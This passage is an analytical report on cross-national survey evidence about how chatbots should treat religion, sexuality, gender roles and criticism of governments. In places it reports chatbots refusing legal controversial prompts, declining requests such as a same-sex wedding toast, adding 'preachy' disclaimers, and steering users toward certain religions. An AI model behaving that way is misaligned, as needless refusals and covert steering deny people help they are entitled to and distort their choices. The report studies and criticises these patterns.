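In a 2026 survey by the research firm Barna, 74% of American adults worried about AI misinterpreting Scripture, according to Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*. Among practicing Christians, 83% worried about this, as did 94% of pastors. If practicing Christians are a quarter of American adults, about 71% of other adults share the worry. People with this worry presumably want chatbots to avoid misreading Scripture.

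Accuracy is harder to define when members of a religion disagree. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models' advice fits the user's religion. To write its Protestant part, the researchers compared the advice that seven Protestant traditions would give on the same everyday questions, based on the texts each considers authoritative. The practical advice was identical on 78% of the questions. On the rest, a chatbot that presented one answer as the Protestant view would misdescribe at least one tradition.

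A chatbot can usually avoid this problem by attributing each doctrine to the church that teaches it. People can accept that others believe a doctrine without believing it themselves, so publics probably come closest to agreement on this approach. But we can't infer from American worries about Scripture what Pakistanis or Israelis would accept as a fair account of their own religions.

### Giving religious guidance

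Americans are much more divided about religious guidance from AI. Pew Research Center found that 73% think AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. The survey covered about 5,000 people, according to Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025). But 46% accepted at least a small role for AI in mental health support, so people weren't rejecting AI in all personal matters.

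Barna's survey seems to point the other way. Gloo, Barna's partner in the research, which sells technology to churches, reports that one in three American adults, and 44% of Millennials, considered AI's spiritual guidance as trustworthy as a pastor's. If both surveys are right, at least 6% of Americans hold both views. They may think little of pastors' advice, or believe that spiritual advice should come from a person even if a machine could give it equally well. Barna concludes that Christians have not made up their minds.

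Neither question covers what a chatbot should do when someone asks for guidance. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether she may delay a prayer until her shift ends. People who told Pew that AI should play no role might want the chatbot to refuse, send her to an imam, or report what different schools of Islamic law hold without choosing one.

Evidence from other countries is less direct. The Collective Intelligence Project found in its 2025 dialogues that people trusted AI chatbots more than faith leaders. That result concerns trust in general, so someone who trusts a chatbot more than a priest overall might still want a priest when dying.

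Among PRISM's 1,500 participants, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only five requests for a devout model. One person asked for attention to spiritual life, one opposed it, and another wanted answers that fit their own religious views. These few mentions don't show that people reject religious guidance, since the answers were short and, especially, since PRISM largely missed the most religious parts of the world. There is stronger evidence of opposition among participants who objected to a biased chatbot, some of whom named religious bodies as a possible source of bias. They would probably dislike a chatbot that issued religious rulings on its own authority.

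Pope Leo XIV warned in his May 2026 encyclical that AI could erode human judgment, deepen inequality and make war easier, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026). Religious institutions' views can differ from those of their members, so this is evidence of the Vatican's position, not of what Catholics want from a chatbot.

FaithfulBench also takes its standard from religious texts. It contains 555 dilemmas from seven religious traditions and a secular one. After a model gives its first answer, a simulated user pushes back once. Two AI judges then score the advice from −1 (it goes against the user's tradition) to +1 (a wise companion from that tradition would endorse it).

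In one case, a Catholic has to make medical decisions for a father who is dying of cancer, and the siblings favor assisted dying. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had information that the user was a practicing Catholic. It explained the Church's objection, rejected the idea that the alternative was agony, and suggested calling a priest, which earned a score of +1. When the user then asked it to set faith aside and give the sensible answer, Terra did so, writing that the father's own free choice would carry great weight under secular ethics. Its score fell to −1.

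The second answer failed by the standard of the Catechism, but the user had asked for it, and many PRISM participants wanted chatbots to leave decisions to people. A sincere Catholic might want to hear both answers before deciding. The test measures agreement with Catholic teaching, so it cannot show how many Catholics would want to hear both. A company that adopted the test's standard would follow religious authorities and disappoint believers who disagree with them or want to think a question through without them.

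Believers of different faiths may agree more readily that a chatbot should treat their religions equally. Axios reports that when people asked about converting, every model in a recent study steered them in a consistent way, and the models tended to favor Catholicism, Sikhism and the Baha'i faith and to disfavor Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Both a Sikh and an atheist could object to this, even though the models favor Sikhism.

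### Criticizing or joking about a faith

The evidence on jokes is mostly indirect. Participants in Meta and Stanford's 2023 forum wanted chatbots to be inoffensive by default, but many may have been thinking of swearing rather than religion. The people who disagreed about the "God's law" comment were judging a stranger's remark rather than what a chatbot may write on request.

*A New Way to Look at the Data*, a study of similarity between groups of people, suggests that most groups would give similar answers about whether it is appropriate to joke about a religion or burn its scriptures. They would differ more over whether such acts deserve corporal or capital punishment. The study did not test either claim, though it did find relatively little similarity between countries on personal moral issues.

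A chatbot that never mocks a religion unprompted might suit most people in almost every country. Requests for religious jokes are harder to handle. Many people who would find a sketch about a bishop tasteless might still want a comedian to be able to write it. Some countries also punish insults to religion, which limits what a company can offer there regardless of what its users want.

Criticism of religion should be treated separately from mockery, because believers need criticism too. A seminary student assigned to answer the best arguments against the existence of God might ask a chatbot for those arguments, and a refusal would hinder the student's coursework. A survey that asked only about "offending religion" would not distinguish criticism from mockery.

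### Assuming the user's faith

People who ask for help with grief or guilt often don't mention religion, so the chatbot has to decide whether to bring it up. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect some reference to religion in answers to questions such as "How to practice forgiveness?" Each person rated ten of 343 questions, from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The researchers then checked how often AI models mentioned religion, using the 150 questions on which people and models differed most. Axios gives these results:

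| Subject | People expected religion | Models mentioned religion |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Personal ethics | 45% | 5% |

The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. Each question received only about 33 ratings, which gives a margin of error of up to 17 points, so choosing the questions with the largest gaps favored those whose ratings were high by chance. Across all 343 questions, the typical rating was "maybe". The models may also have been judged too strictly. One GPT-5.4 answer that suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor" was counted as containing no religion, although the rules gave credit for mentioning any religious leader.

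A more serious problem is that the survey asked what people would expect in a conversation between two ordinary people, not what they want a chatbot to say. For "How old is the universe?", the human score for expecting religion was 65%, but many of those people would surely be satisfied if a chatbot just answered 13.8 billion years.

The survey is more useful for comparing Americans with one another. Religious people expected religion in a chatbot's answers more often than others did, but nonreligious people also gave moderate ratings. Wingate and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could mention religion as one possible source of help, or ask whether the user wants advice from a religious perspective.

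A user can also guide a chatbot's advice by mentioning their faith. Kadous and colleagues found that when models weren't told a user's religion, they gave secular, therapeutic advice, which on average went against the user's tradition for two of the eight traditions studied. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the user practiced a particular religion and wanted to live by it, scores for Sunni Muslims rose by half a point, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served traditions shrank from 0.55 to 0.31. The models still often gave way when the user pushed back, unless they were also given a one-page guide to the tradition. The exact scores are uncertain because they come from AI judges, one of which was also among the five models tested.

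### Whether the country is the right unit

General surveys of religion cover far more countries, but they are only a proxy for what people want from chatbots. At least 90% of adults in Senegal, Mali, Tanzania and several other African countries say religion is very important in their lives, according to Trust Magazine's *Religion's Importance Varies Around the World*. The World Economic Forum's *Have a little faith* (2019) gives 80% for India and 53% for the United States. Most European countries are among the lowest.

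These gaps are large compared with those found in research on chatbots. If 90% of Senegalese and 53% of Americans call religion very important, differences between the two countries account for about 17% of the variation in answers. The highest such share calculated for the 2023 forum was 6.6%.

*Religion and global cultural diversity*, by Bentzen, Knudsen and colleagues, used surveys from 117 countries to calculate how much of the variation in people's answers was between countries. Countries differed five to ten times more in the importance people gave to religion than in the importance they gave to family, politics or work. Religion still stood out when the researchers compared countries on the same continent or people of the same denomination. Much of the variation came from how strongly people practiced their religion, regardless of which religion it was.

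A company might therefore do better to group users by religion than by country. *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan, 2021) used World Values Survey answers from 243,118 people in 88 countries to test how much people of the same faith have in common. It compared the variation between two groups with the variation within them, using a measure from population biology.

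People who shared a religion and a level of commitment to it were more alike than other people, even if they lived in different countries. This held when the researchers left out questions explicitly about religion. Nonreligious people in different countries also resembled one another. But two of the researchers explain in UBC Psychology's *Q&A* that cultural differences between countries were much larger than those between religions.

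The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Bentzen and colleagues compared subjects and found that countries differ most on religion, while White and colleagues compared ways of grouping people and found that, across many subjects, country matters more than religion. Neither result supports sorting chatbot users by denomination. A committed Christian in Brazil and a committed Muslim in Indonesia may both want a chatbot to take prayer seriously, while the Brazilian's nominally Christian neighbor may find the subject awkward.

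How strongly a person practices a religion is a more promising guide, since it mattered in both studies and in the American survey by Wingate and colleagues. But a company usually can't observe this, and guessing it from a name or old conversations would use personal data in a way that many people accept only if they know about it.

Even strong faith is an imperfect guide to what someone wants from AI. If 53% of Americans consider religion very important and 73% want AI to have no role in advising people about their faith, at least 26% must hold both views. The surveys are several years apart, but the overlap is too large for that to matter much. These people may want AI kept out of religion because they respect religion.

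### One grieving user, four readings

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* uses an invented example in which a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." The chatbot could express hope that the user's faith will bring them strength, or it could say that healing takes time. When the user's beliefs are unknown, the right default depends on which of the four readings is correct.

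If publics in different countries want much the same thing, they might all prefer a third reply, which expresses sympathy and asks what has been a comfort so far. It lets a religious user bring up God and does not impose God on anyone else. But people who agree that a reply should be kind may disagree about whether this one is. A neutral question could seem cold to a woman who has just buried her husband and believes he is with God.

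If preferences follow cultural regions, the chatbot should offer the spiritual reply in Senegal and the secular one in Sweden. If everyone who considers religion very important wanted the spiritual reply and nobody else did, a spiritual default would suit 80% of Indians but only 53% of Americans. The spiritual reply would also have to stay vague, because a Hindu prayer for the dead would be wrong for an Indian Muslim.

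If people differ mainly within countries, the chatbot should go by what the user has said. Someone who mentions a funeral mass would get the spiritual reply in Stockholm as well as in Dakar. A setting for religious content could serve people who want it every time. Religious users who don't think to mention their faith would still be left out if they hadn't turned the setting on, and a grieving person is unlikely to look for it.

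If sampling and translation produce the differences, a company should be cautious about assuming that a country's choices show what its people want. *Cross-national variation in faith sharing across religious traditions* explains that the Japanese word for "religion" dates from the nineteenth century, when it was coined in response to Christian missions. Most Japanese pray at shrines for good luck, yet say they are not religious. A Japanese widow might reject a reply about "your faith" but welcome a suggestion to visit the family grave, and a survey that offered only the reply about faith would record her as secular.

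A similar mistake could occur in a preference dataset in any language if it included no spiritual reply. In the study behind the example, a set of four ordinary answers from a model included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average.

One survey question could help decide between the readings: "You have lost someone close to you and tell a chatbot that knows nothing about your beliefs. Which reply would you want?" The options would be the spiritual reply, the secular one and the one that asks. The survey would also record how often people pray or take part in rituals, since this is safer than asking whether they are religious. These results would favor each reading:

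| Reading | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Publics want much the same | Most people choose the same reply in every country, whether or not they practice a religion |
| Cultural regions | People who practice equally often choose differently depending on their region |
| Differences within countries | People who practice equally often choose alike in every country |
| Sampling and translation | Gaps between countries mostly disappear with random samples and better wording |

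Average choices could differ between countries even if the third result held, because more people practice a religion in Senegal than in Sweden. A researcher would therefore need enough Swedes who pray daily and enough Senegalese who rarely do. A random sample of 1,000 Senegalese adults would probably include at most about 100 who don't consider religion very important, so the researcher would have to recruit extra people from such minorities.

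## Gender roles and sexuality in chatbot answers

Many people's views on marriage, sex and the roles of men and women come from their religion, so countries that differ on religion may well differ on these subjects too. The subjects also come up in ordinary requests, and a chatbot could answer each of these in at least two ways:

| Request | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| A wife asks how she and her husband should divide the housework | Give both the same amount of free time | Follow the custom that she runs the home and he earns the money |
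| A man wants a toast for his brother's wedding to another man | Write a warm, funny toast | Decline, or offer general good wishes |
| A boy of 15 asks whether he is gay and whether that is wrong | Explain that many people are gay and that it is no fault | Explain that his religion forbids it, and send him to his parents |
| A man asks about the risks of having a boyfriend in a country where same-sex relations are a crime | State the penalties and suggest how to stay safe | State the penalties and advise him to obey the law |

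Refusing to answer is not neutral, because the man who asked for a toast would probably take a refusal as a comment on his brother's marriage.

### Gender in the Community Alignment research

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* provides the most direct evidence. Its exploratory study in five countries covered gender roles, marriage and family, but the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions separated individuals more clearly than these topics did.

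That doesn't mean people agreed about gender. Each participant saw only 14 prompts, based on common uses such as travel and writing, so few of the prompts can have touched on gender. The researchers describe the samples as small and unrepresentative, and say they may have missed values that matter to people.

They then gave gender little room in their survey of 15,000 people. At most four of its 60 prompts offered answers that differed on gender roles, and the average participant saw about one of them. One prompt asked for a summary of the 2023 Women's World Cup. These were the four answers in brief:

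| Researchers' description | Answer |
|---|---|
| Traditional gender roles | The event was exciting, but many players struggle to balance career and family and put their personal lives on hold |
| Balanced | The event was a celebration of women's empowerment, and its players challenge "patriarchal norms" |
| Progressive gender roles | The event was also about equality, and players drew attention to equal pay, LGBTQ+ rights and racial justice |
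| The model's default | Spain won its first title by beating England 1–0 in the final |

Only the default answer includes the winner, so a soccer fan had good reason to choose it whatever their views on women's roles. The "balanced" answer is not really halfway between the other two. A feminist might even prefer the "traditional" answer, since feminists often complain about how hard it is to combine a career with a family.

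Another prompt asked for a famous Peruvian tradition. The traditional answer described Mother's Day and the other three each described a different festival, so people may just have picked the festival that sounded most interesting.

The survey also included a request for a funny wedding toast about a groom the user had once dated, though the researchers used it to compare survival and self-expression values. Three of the four answers assumed that the groom was marrying a woman, which the user had not said. In the default answer, the speaker took credit for teaching the groom to do his own laundry, and the researchers classified this as progressive. A participant who disliked the assumption about the bride could avoid it only by choosing the balanced answer, and the researchers could not tell from the data that this was the reason.

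The paper compares countries on the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions but not on gender roles. The open Community Alignment dataset might allow such a comparison, since it records annotators' country, age and gender. Annotators supplied the opening prompt in about 28,000 of its conversations, and some of those prompts probably concern marriage or sexuality.

No survey seems to ask people in several countries how a chatbot should answer a question about housework or about being gay. Some research examines what chatbots write on these subjects. *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers across Different Country and Religious Contexts* (2024) examined how two chatbots responded to statements hostile to LGBTQ+ people. When the prompt named no country or religion, explicit support for the hostile view made up 0.56% of one chatbot's content and 1.60% of the other's.

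The chatbots also wrote that people should respect diverse opinions. The researchers thought this could count as support for LGBTQ+ rights, because the user had just attacked those rights. But the user could equally take it as respect for his own opinion, so wide agreement with the phrase in a survey would be weak evidence of support for LGBTQ+ rights.

### Disapproval of homosexuality in 25 countries

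Polls about morality cover many more countries, but like polls about religion they are only a proxy. For the Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026) reported on national surveys from the first half of 2025. Respondents said whether each of nine behaviors was morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. Six of the nine concern sex or the family. The between-country shares here are calculated from the published percentages, with equal weight for each country:

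| Behavior | Lowest share calling it unacceptable | Highest share | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | Germany and Sweden, 5% | Nigeria, 96% | 33% |
| Having an abortion | Sweden, 5% | Indonesia, 93% | 26% |
| Getting a divorce | Sweden, 4% | India, 65% | 16% |
| Using contraceptives | Sweden, 1% | India, 48% | 15% |
| Viewing pornography (not asked in India) | Japan, 20% | Indonesia and Nigeria, 85% | 12% |
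| Married people having an affair | France, 53% | Indonesia and Turkey, 92% | 6% |

The figure for homosexuality is the highest for any of Pew's nine behaviors and five times the highest between-country share in the 2023 forum. None of the nine is about gender roles, and views on divorce are only loosely related to views on who should cook.

Sampling error can't explain why disapproval of homosexuality ranged from 5% to 96%, since the samples outside the United States averaged almost 1,200 people. Face-to-face interviews may have had some effect, because some people may hide an unpopular view from an interviewer. Pew used them in ten countries, including the five with the highest disapproval, but also in Argentina and Mexico, where only 19% and 24% disapproved.

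Some results fit the idea of cultural regions. Disapproval was 8% or less in Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, and between 19% and 28% in the three Latin American countries. Other neighboring countries differed widely. Disapproval was 56% in South Korea and 21% in Japan, and 39% in the United States and 15% in Canada, although the cultural map groups the United States with Canada. South Africa's figure (49%) was about as far from Nigeria's as from Sweden's.

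In many countries, men disapproved of homosexuality more than women did. The widest gap was in Greece, where 40% of men and 20% of women called it unacceptable. In Britain the figures were 20% and 11%. If half the respondents were women, a respondent's sex would explain only about 5% of the variation in answers even in Greece. Older adults also tended to disapprove more than younger ones.

In the United States, 59% of Protestants and 34% of Catholics called homosexuality wrong, a wider gap than the one between Greek men and women. A chatbot that reflected the average American view would be too permissive for many of those Protestants and too strict for most other Americans.

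National opinion can also change within a few years. According to MambaOnline's *Almost Half of South Africans Believe Homosexuality Is Morally Wrong*, the share of South Africans who hold that belief fell from 62% in 2013 to 49% in the latest survey. Over the same period, the share of people who called divorce wrong fell from 59% to 30% in Kenya but rose from 53% to 65% in India. A company that used such figures to set a chatbot's default for a country would have to keep updating it, and could not assume that every country was becoming more permissive.

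### From disapproval to a norm for AI

Someone can disapprove of homosexuality and still want a chatbot to explain it without judgment. A mother who has just learned that her daughter is gay may believe homosexuality is a sin and still need help keeping the family together. A pastor may want to know the research findings before he preaches on the subject.

The same is true of affairs. Pew found that 77% of adults in the median country call them unacceptable. But a man who asks a chatbot how to save his marriage after an affair probably doesn't want a lecture, and many people who disapprove of what he did would want him to get useful advice.

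Accepting homosexuality doesn't determine how people want a chatbot to answer questions about sex. A Swedish father who has no objection to homosexuality might still prefer that a chatbot tell a 12-year-old to ask her parents about sex.

The survey of 15,000 people is a partial test of whether attitudes to homosexuality carry over to chatbots. Disapproval of homosexuality varies widely across its five countries, from 12% in France and Italy to 28% in Brazil, 39% in the United States and 59% in India. The between-country share for these five is 15%. Indian and French respondents' scores for the answers they chose still looked similar. If the attitudes carried over, Indians should have chosen survival answers more often than the French, because whether homosexuality is justifiable is one of the questions behind the self-expression dimension.

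The researchers concluded that social science surveys shouldn't be assumed to apply directly to chatbots. That warning is sound, but the test was weak because it used everyday prompts. The results suggest that people who disapprove of homosexuality don't want different advice about redecorating a living room, though they may still want a different answer for the boy who asks whether he is gay.

How much the step matters is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose that in every country, half of the people who disapprove of homosexuality want a chatbot to discourage the boy, along with a tenth of everyone else:

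| Country | Call homosexuality unacceptable (Pew) | Would want the chatbot to discourage him (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5% | 12% |
| India | 59% | 34% |
| Nigeria | 96% | 48% |

The gap between Sweden and Nigeria would shrink from 91 points to 36, and no country would have a majority in favor of discouraging him. If instead nine-tenths of those who disapprove wanted him discouraged, the Nigerian figure would be 87%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer, or whether the proportion is the same in every country. Researchers could find out by asking the same people both questions.

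The adults polled also differ from the people who make these requests. A boy who asks whether he is gay is much more likely to be gay than the average Nigerian adult, and at 15 he is too young for Pew's survey. Few people who object to same-sex weddings will ever need a toast for one, so a default of refusing to write such toasts would mostly affect people who want them, and supporters of the refusal would hardly notice.

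### Local norms and the minorities who live under them

Defenders of local norms can reply that a chatbot's answers affect more people than the one who asks. A Kenyan father might say that raising his son is his responsibility, and that a foreign company should not privately tell the boy his family and church are wrong. He believes that homosexuality would harm his son and that a loving parent should steer him away from it. Four-fifths of Kenyan adults call homosexuality morally unacceptable, and they had no say in how the company trained its model. He could add that Swedes would be outraged if a Kenyan company's chatbot told their children that homosexuality was a sin.

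The father can also point out that millions of private answers have a combined effect on society. If every teenager in the country gets the same reassurance from the same chatbot, the chatbot's company may change the country's morals without anyone having voted for it.

His son might disagree. He already hears the majority's view at home, at school and in church, so he learns nothing new from a chatbot that repeats it. He may have nobody else he can safely ask. He is as Kenyan as his father, and would say that his neighbors' opinion of him gives them no right to decide what he may learn about himself. He could lose his home if he confides in the wrong person, whereas a frank answer from a chatbot would do his neighbors very little harm.

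*I had nobody to turn to* (2026) examines why LGBTQ+ people do or do not ask chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Its survey covers gender-affirming care (medical care that supports a person's gender identity) and the side effects of drugs such as estrogen and PrEP, which prevents HIV infection. The researchers wanted to know whether chatbots give useful guidance on these subjects or respond with "preachy" disclaimers. An evasive answer could endanger the health of someone taking one of these drugs, regardless of what most people think of the reason for taking it.

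Polls can't settle this dispute, because the father and son could accept every figure and still disagree. The son could cite South Africa's figures as proof that a majority's view can change, and the father could cite them as an example of the change he fears.

The father and son might still agree on parts of an answer. Both have reason to want the chatbot to state the law correctly, since the son needs to know the danger and the father wants him to take it seriously. Both could accept the statement that most Kenyans consider homosexuality wrong, because it is true. They would disagree about whether the chatbot should also say the majority is mistaken, and whether it should help the son keep a relationship secret.

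Housework is harder to describe as a conflict between a majority and a minority, because many women support the traditional roles that might seem to disadvantage them. Evans and colleagues attribute most of India's growing disapproval of divorce to women. An Indian wife who asks how to divide the housework may want an equal split, or she may want her husband to respect the work she regards as hers. A chatbot could not infer which she wants from her sex or country, but it could ask her before suggesting anything.

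## Deference to governments and criticism of national leaders

People also ask chatbots about those who govern them. Suppose a woman asks whether inflation in her country has really fallen as far as the president claims. Someone who thinks the chatbot should defer to her government might want any of these things:

- It should use official sources, such as the figures of the national statistics office.
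- It should follow national law, for instance by leaving out an accusation that would count as defamation there.
- It should refuse to criticize leaders, so it would not say whether the president's claim is false.

People can want AI to defer to government in some ways but not others. An economist may insist that a chatbot use official figures because they prove the president wrong. A lawyer may want chatbots to obey the law on incitement and still expect them to list a minister's broken promises. We can't infer which kinds of deference people would accept from their respect for superiors, even if that respect is a moral universal.

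### What governments require

Government rules for chatbots are evidence of what governments want, which may differ from what their citizens want. FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators* says that chatbots in China, such as DeepSeek, have to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen, even in versions released in the West. FIRE is an American free-speech group, and Jacob Mchangama, who wrote the article, heads a think tank that opposes such rules.

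Other governments have intervened over specific chatbot answers. Google's chatbot Gemini wrote that some experts had called policies of Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi fascist. The Indian government accused Google of breaking the law, and Google restricted Gemini's answers about Modi for much of 2024. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some posts by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after it insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

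Democracies also punish some mockery of politicians. The editor of a far-right German outlet received a seven-month suspended sentence for sharing a fake picture of the interior minister with a sign reading "I hate freedom of speech." A chatbot that followed German law might refuse to make such a picture, even if its company did not want to protect ministers.

Companies also restrict chatbots for their own reasons. Mchangama's think tank tested six chatbots with 268 prompts on controversial but legal topics. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts in 2024 and about 25% a year later. A user who gets no answer about a leader often can't tell whether the cause is a law, an official's complaint or the company's caution.

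The popularity of a restricted chatbot doesn't show that its users like the restrictions. People in China may use DeepSeek because it is good at mathematics, and its legal competitors there have to follow the same rules.

### National organizations in the 2023 forum

Meta and Stanford's 2023 forum in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States came closest to asking people about official sources. These are the percentages in favor before and after deliberation, as Chang and colleagues report them:

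| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw information from the user's national organizations | 67 → 69 | 42 → 51 | 54 → 61 | 48 → 59 |
| Draw perspectives from them, regardless of their human rights records or treatment of marginalized groups | 53.5 → 43.7 | 28.3 → 30.0 | 34.5 → 34.4 | 35.3 → 38.7 |
| Draw perspectives from them, unless these conflict with fundamental human rights or marginalize some groups | 53.4 → 61.3 | 57.5 → 70.4 | 59.5 → 68.1 | 51.4 → 62.4 |
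| Draw perspectives from international organizations, even if these conflict with local or national ones | 70.0 → 62.4 | 64.5 → 62.7 | 47.1 → 55.1 | 52.0 → 54.8 |
| Cite local media and national organizations' guidance, even if it contradicts the chatbot maker's values | 66.6 → 62.3 | 67.5 → 71.2 | 68.8 → 75.2 | 58.3 → 64.0 |

After deliberation, support for using national perspectives was higher with the human rights condition in every country, by 18 points in Brazil, 24 in the United States, 34 in Spain and 40 in Germany. Chang and colleagues conclude that participants cared more about whether an organization respected human rights than about whether it was local, national or international.

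Brazilians came to this view during the forum. At the start, the human rights condition made no difference to their support, and they were the only public with a majority for using national perspectives regardless of human rights. By the end, that majority had gone, and differences between countries accounted for only about 1% of the variation in responses to the unconditional version.

The condition would be hard to apply, because few governments admit that their positions violate human rights. If a ministry defended arresting protesters as a matter of public order, the company would have to decide whether to leave out the ministry's view. None of these proposals settles who should make that decision.

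Majorities in all four countries wanted perspectives from international organizations, even where these conflict with national ones. In Germany, at least a third of participants must have favored both including these perspectives and using national ones conditionally. A chatbot could satisfy them by reporting both views and naming who holds each.

Some participants may have taken "national organizations" to mean medical associations or consumer groups rather than the government. The forum's results are therefore only indirect evidence about official sources, and they don't address obeying the law or sparing leaders from criticism.

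All four countries are democracies, and the same rule could have different effects elsewhere. A chatbot that cites local media will often show a German user newspapers that criticize the chancellor. Where the state controls the press, a chatbot that cites local media alongside national guidance could just be repeating the government's position.

American support rose for all seven of the forum's proposals about perspectives, including those without a human rights condition. Talking to a chatbot can have similar effects to deliberation. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals, including many from the forum, with AI models. Average opinion on the forum's proposals tended to move in the same direction as it had there. Chatbots might therefore influence people's views on which sources chatbots should use. If a government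 required every chatbot to favor official sources, later surveys might find that the public approved.

### Saudi Arabia and Turkey in the 2024 forum

The 2024 forum included Saudi Arabia and Turkey, where criticizing the government can be dangerous. But its 19 proposals dealt with matters such as what AI agents remember, how they respond to emotions and whether they ask clarifying questions, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab. None of the proposals the summary describes concerns governments, national sources or political criticism.

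The nearest result comes from *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, which reports that participants preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardized ones. Yadav's *Public Attitudes Toward AI in Saudi Arabia* found that Saudi support for such tailoring rose after deliberation. This support doesn't amount to support for political limits, though a government might cite it as a mandate for them. A Saudi can want an agent to know her dialect and plan around prayer times without wanting it to protect ministers from criticism.

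People may also want to define their own culture. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* found that participants in India and the United States wanted agents to tailor their behavior to what users tell them rather than guess from location or language. Political limits that apply to everyone in a country would not give users that choice.

Even if the 2024 agenda had included criticism of leaders, the answers would have been hard to trust. Participants in a deliberative poll explain their views to strangers from their own country, so a Saudi who favored criticizing the government would have had to say so in front of other Saudis. Those who stayed silent could still have answered the questionnaire honestly, but the group would have heard mostly from people who felt safe speaking.

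### Criticism of governments in 33 countries

Surveys of free speech cover more countries and ask about criticism directly. Skaaning and Krishnarajan (2021), in *Who Cares about Free Speech?*, surveyed online panels in 33 countries. They asked whether people should be able to criticize the government's policies in public, or whether the government should be able to prevent this in some circumstances. In the median country, 90% chose the freedom to criticize. These are some of the results:

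| Country | People should be able to criticize the government's policies |
|---|---|
| India | 67% |
| Pakistan | 70% |
| Malaysia | 74% |
| Egypt | 76% |
| Turkey | 78% |
| Russia | 85% |
| United States | 88% |
| Germany | 94% |
| Sweden | 95% |
| Venezuela | 96% |

India's figure was the lowest of the 33 countries, so large majorities in every country favored allowing criticism. With each country weighted equally, differences between countries account for about 6% of the variation in answers, compared with about 15% for statements that offend the respondent's own religion.

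The results fit the cultural map only loosely. Support for allowing criticism of national leaders was high in Sweden and lower in Pakistan and Egypt, as the map would predict, but it reached 91% in Tunisia, which is also mainly Muslim. Support in Russia and the United States differed by only 3 percentage points. Within the United States, 93% of people aged 55 and over wanted to allow such criticism, compared with 81% of those under 35.

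People's answers may also depend on who is in power. A month after Joe Biden became president, 93% of Donald Trump's voters and 88% of Biden's wanted to allow criticism of the government. Skaaning and Krishnarajan think the order would probably have been reversed if Trump had still been in office. Americans might likewise want a chatbot to be gentle about a president they voted for and frank about one they voted against.

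These questions were about what people may say, and support for human speech doesn't always extend to AI. The Future of Free Speech (2025), Mchangama's think tank, ran a new round in 33 countries in October 2024 with questions about generative AI. As Latham reports, the questions covered content offensive to minorities or religion, insults to the national flag, and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) of politicians. Mchangama told her that most Americans would allow people to insult the flag but far fewer would allow AI-generated insults.

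Deepfakes had the least support of the four, with no more than 38% of respondents in any country approving of them, according to FIRE. But people may object to deepfakes because they deceive. For example, a faked video of a president taking a bribe could ruin someone innocent. An accurate list of the president's broken promises would deceive nobody, so opposition to deepfakes is weak evidence about whether people want chatbots to criticize leaders.

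Views on human speech may not predict which countries are stricter about AI. India and Pakistan had the lowest support for criticizing the government in 2021 but were among the most permissive toward AI-generated speech in the later survey, according to NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds*.

Many people want governments to limit AI and also worry that governments will abuse that power. The American magazine Reason reports 53% support in the United States for government regulation of AI-generated speech. In a May 2025 FIRE poll, 69% of respondents were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. If both figures hold for Americans in general, at least 22% support such regulation despite this concern.

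### Trust in one's own country to regulate AI

A government might also point to its citizens' trust. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 13,696 adults in 12 countries on how much they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. About eight in ten adults in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their country to do so. The share was around 40% or lower in Peru, Chile, Colombia, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. In Malaysia, Colombia, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem, about a quarter or more were unsure.

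Pakistanis who trust their government to regulate AI do not necessarily want chatbots to defer to it. Someone can trust a regulator to stop chatbots from leaking medical records and still want chatbots to report that a minister took bribes. Pew also asked about effectiveness, and a person may expect the government to control AI effectively without liking what it will do with that control.

The answers about foreign powers show the problem with that inference. In the median country, 43% of respondents trusted China to regulate AI effectively, but presumably few of them wanted their chatbots to repeat the Chinese government's positions. The answers partly reflect how respondents feel about the country in general. Among Peruvians, 57% of those with a favorable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavorable view.

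Pakistan's figures also suggest that the same person can trust the government and want the freedom to criticize it. If 80% of Pakistanis trust their country to regulate AI and 70% think people should be able to criticize the government's policies, at least half hold both views. The surveys were five years apart and reached different people, so the exact overlap is uncertain.

Low trust in a government also doesn't mean people want AI to defy it. A Peruvian who expects the government to regulate AI badly may still want a chatbot to use the official vaccination schedule.

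### Hidden opinions and the list experiment

People who live under a repressive government may not tell a stranger what they think of it. Preference falsification means stating a view that one does not hold because one's real view seems unsafe or unwelcome. A man in Cairo who fears that the police will see his answer might tell an interviewer that chatbots should never criticize the president. People in Stockholm might exaggerate their tolerance because they would be embarrassed to seem intolerant.

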